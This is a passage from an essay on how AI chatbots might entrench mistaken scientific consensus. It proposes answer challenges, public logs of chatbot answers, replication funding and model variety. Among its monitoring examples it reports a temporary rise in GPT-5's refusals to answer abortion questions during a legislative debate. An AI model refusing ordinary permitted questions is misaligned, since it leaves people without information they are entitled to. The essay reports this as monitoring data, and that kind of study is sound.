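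A drawback of triggers is that a developer that rewrote its answers after every striking trial would often have to change them back. Triggers also respond only to published evidence. A trigger would have helped ulcer patients once antibiotic trials were published, but it could not have helped Marshall in 1982, when he needed people to run those trials.

Marshall might have gained more from a way to challenge the standing answer. A developer could accept written cases against an answer and publish its decision with reasons. Dissenters would then have to persuade one reviewer instead of millions of people who had all heard the opposite. Chatbots' rating buttons don't offer this, because users who press them get no reasoned reply.

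A US precedent is the Data Quality Act of 2000, which lets people ask federal agencies to correct information they publish. The Salt Institute, an industry group, used it in 2003 to challenge official claims that eating less salt lowers almost everyone's blood pressure. The agency rejected the challenge and the courts dismissed the lawsuit that followed, but the case shows that industry groups have the lawyers and the motive to use such a channel. A developer could discourage abuse by requiring challengers to present new data or identify a specific error, and by publishing who paid for each challenge. Requiring senior credentials would be a mistake, since Marshall was a trainee.

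### Keeping a log of answers

Checking whether triggers and challenges work requires a record of what chatbots used to say, which is hard to build afterwards. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok's political answers changed between releases, but researchers can no longer query Grok 3.

Chatbot services can also change without any announcement. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026), five chatbot configurations scored 55 real and hypothetical policies twice a day for 30 days. Three changes to the services shifted the scores with little or no sign to users. Claude Sonnet 5's scores changed on exactly the days when it reported a later knowledge cutoff. Mistral's scores shifted in the middle of the month, when its chat service changed. Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral scores on five days in the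 week before its successor came out. Most judgements were otherwise stable, and switching chatbots usually changed them more than waiting a month did.

Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, want permanent public monitoring. Their own project, AI Watchman, asks models about hundreds of social topics every week. In September 2025, while Texas was debating a bill on abortion medication, it recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer questions about abortion. The rise ended a week later. The log can't show why this happened.

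Monitoring is expensive because a chatbot's answers to the same question vary by chance. Metaxa and Engler recommend asking each question 15 to 25 times. At 20 repeats, asking ten chatbots 100 questions every week would take just over a million answers a year. Metaxa and Engler also worry that companies may sue researchers, and they ask legislators to protect this work.

These projects concentrate on politics and social issues. A log of medical and scientific answers could test the critics' main prediction directly, by recording how long each chatbot takes to change its answer after a major trial and comparing that with how long guidelines and textbooks take. The log could also show whether a chatbot's owner had changed which authorities the chatbot relies on.

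### Paying for people to check

Funders can pay some scientists to look for errors even if most defer to the consensus. In 2016 the Dutch Research Council set aside €3 million for repeating earlier studies, which brings scientists little credit. This work is slow. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 well-known papers, but by 2021 it had completed only 50, from 23 papers, partly because the original papers left out necessary details.

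Replication tests published findings, so it does little for ideas that nobody has tested. Funding lotteries may help those ideas more. Since 2013 New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some grants by drawing at random from proposals that reviewers consider workable and potentially transformative. Reviewers can still reject unsound plans, but they don't rank the rest, so an unpopular proposal that passes review has the same chance as any other. The drawback is that some money goes to projects that a good reviewer would have recognized as less promising.

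Software can reduce the work of checking. A program called statcheck recalculates the statistics in psychology papers, and in 2016 its developers reported that about one paper in eight contained an error that might have changed a statistical conclusion. AI could extend such checks to methods and citations, but false alarms would take up much of the specialists' time. Suppose 100 of 10,000 accepted findings are seriously wrong, and an AI flags 80% of those along with 5% of the sound ones. Specialists would have only 575 findings to check, but about six in seven of those would be sound. An AI that judged findings by how well they fit the textbooks would do worse, because it would flag dissenters' papers and miss errors that are in the textbooks. Checking findings against the original data avoids this problem.

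### Accuracy now or correction later

Using a variety of models can make some answers worse, whereas labels, logs and replication cost money but don't have that effect. Suppose a mistaken guideline harms 1,000 patients a year and would last ten years if everyone used the single best model. Suppose also that using several weaker models instead would harm another 200 patients a year through worse advice on other subjects. That is 2,000 patients over ten years, so variety is worthwhile only if it ends the mistake more than two years sooner. The real figures aren't known for any field, and the patients harmed by the worse advice are mostly not the ones who benefit later.

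Patients can avoid most of that downside. A chatbot often can't tell who is asking, but a researcher can choose a different tool. Patients could keep using the most accurate model available while scientists used several less conventional ones to look for neglected ideas. A weak suggestion would then waste some of a researcher's time, and a strong one would still have to be tested in a trial before it reached patients.

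Companies have little reason to pay for this variety themselves. A developer that accepts lower accuracy loses customers, while everyone, including its rivals, benefits when its model helps expose an error. Hodel and West therefore suggest subsidies for specialized models trained on less common material, and compare them to the tax exemption that helps American credit unions survive alongside large banks.
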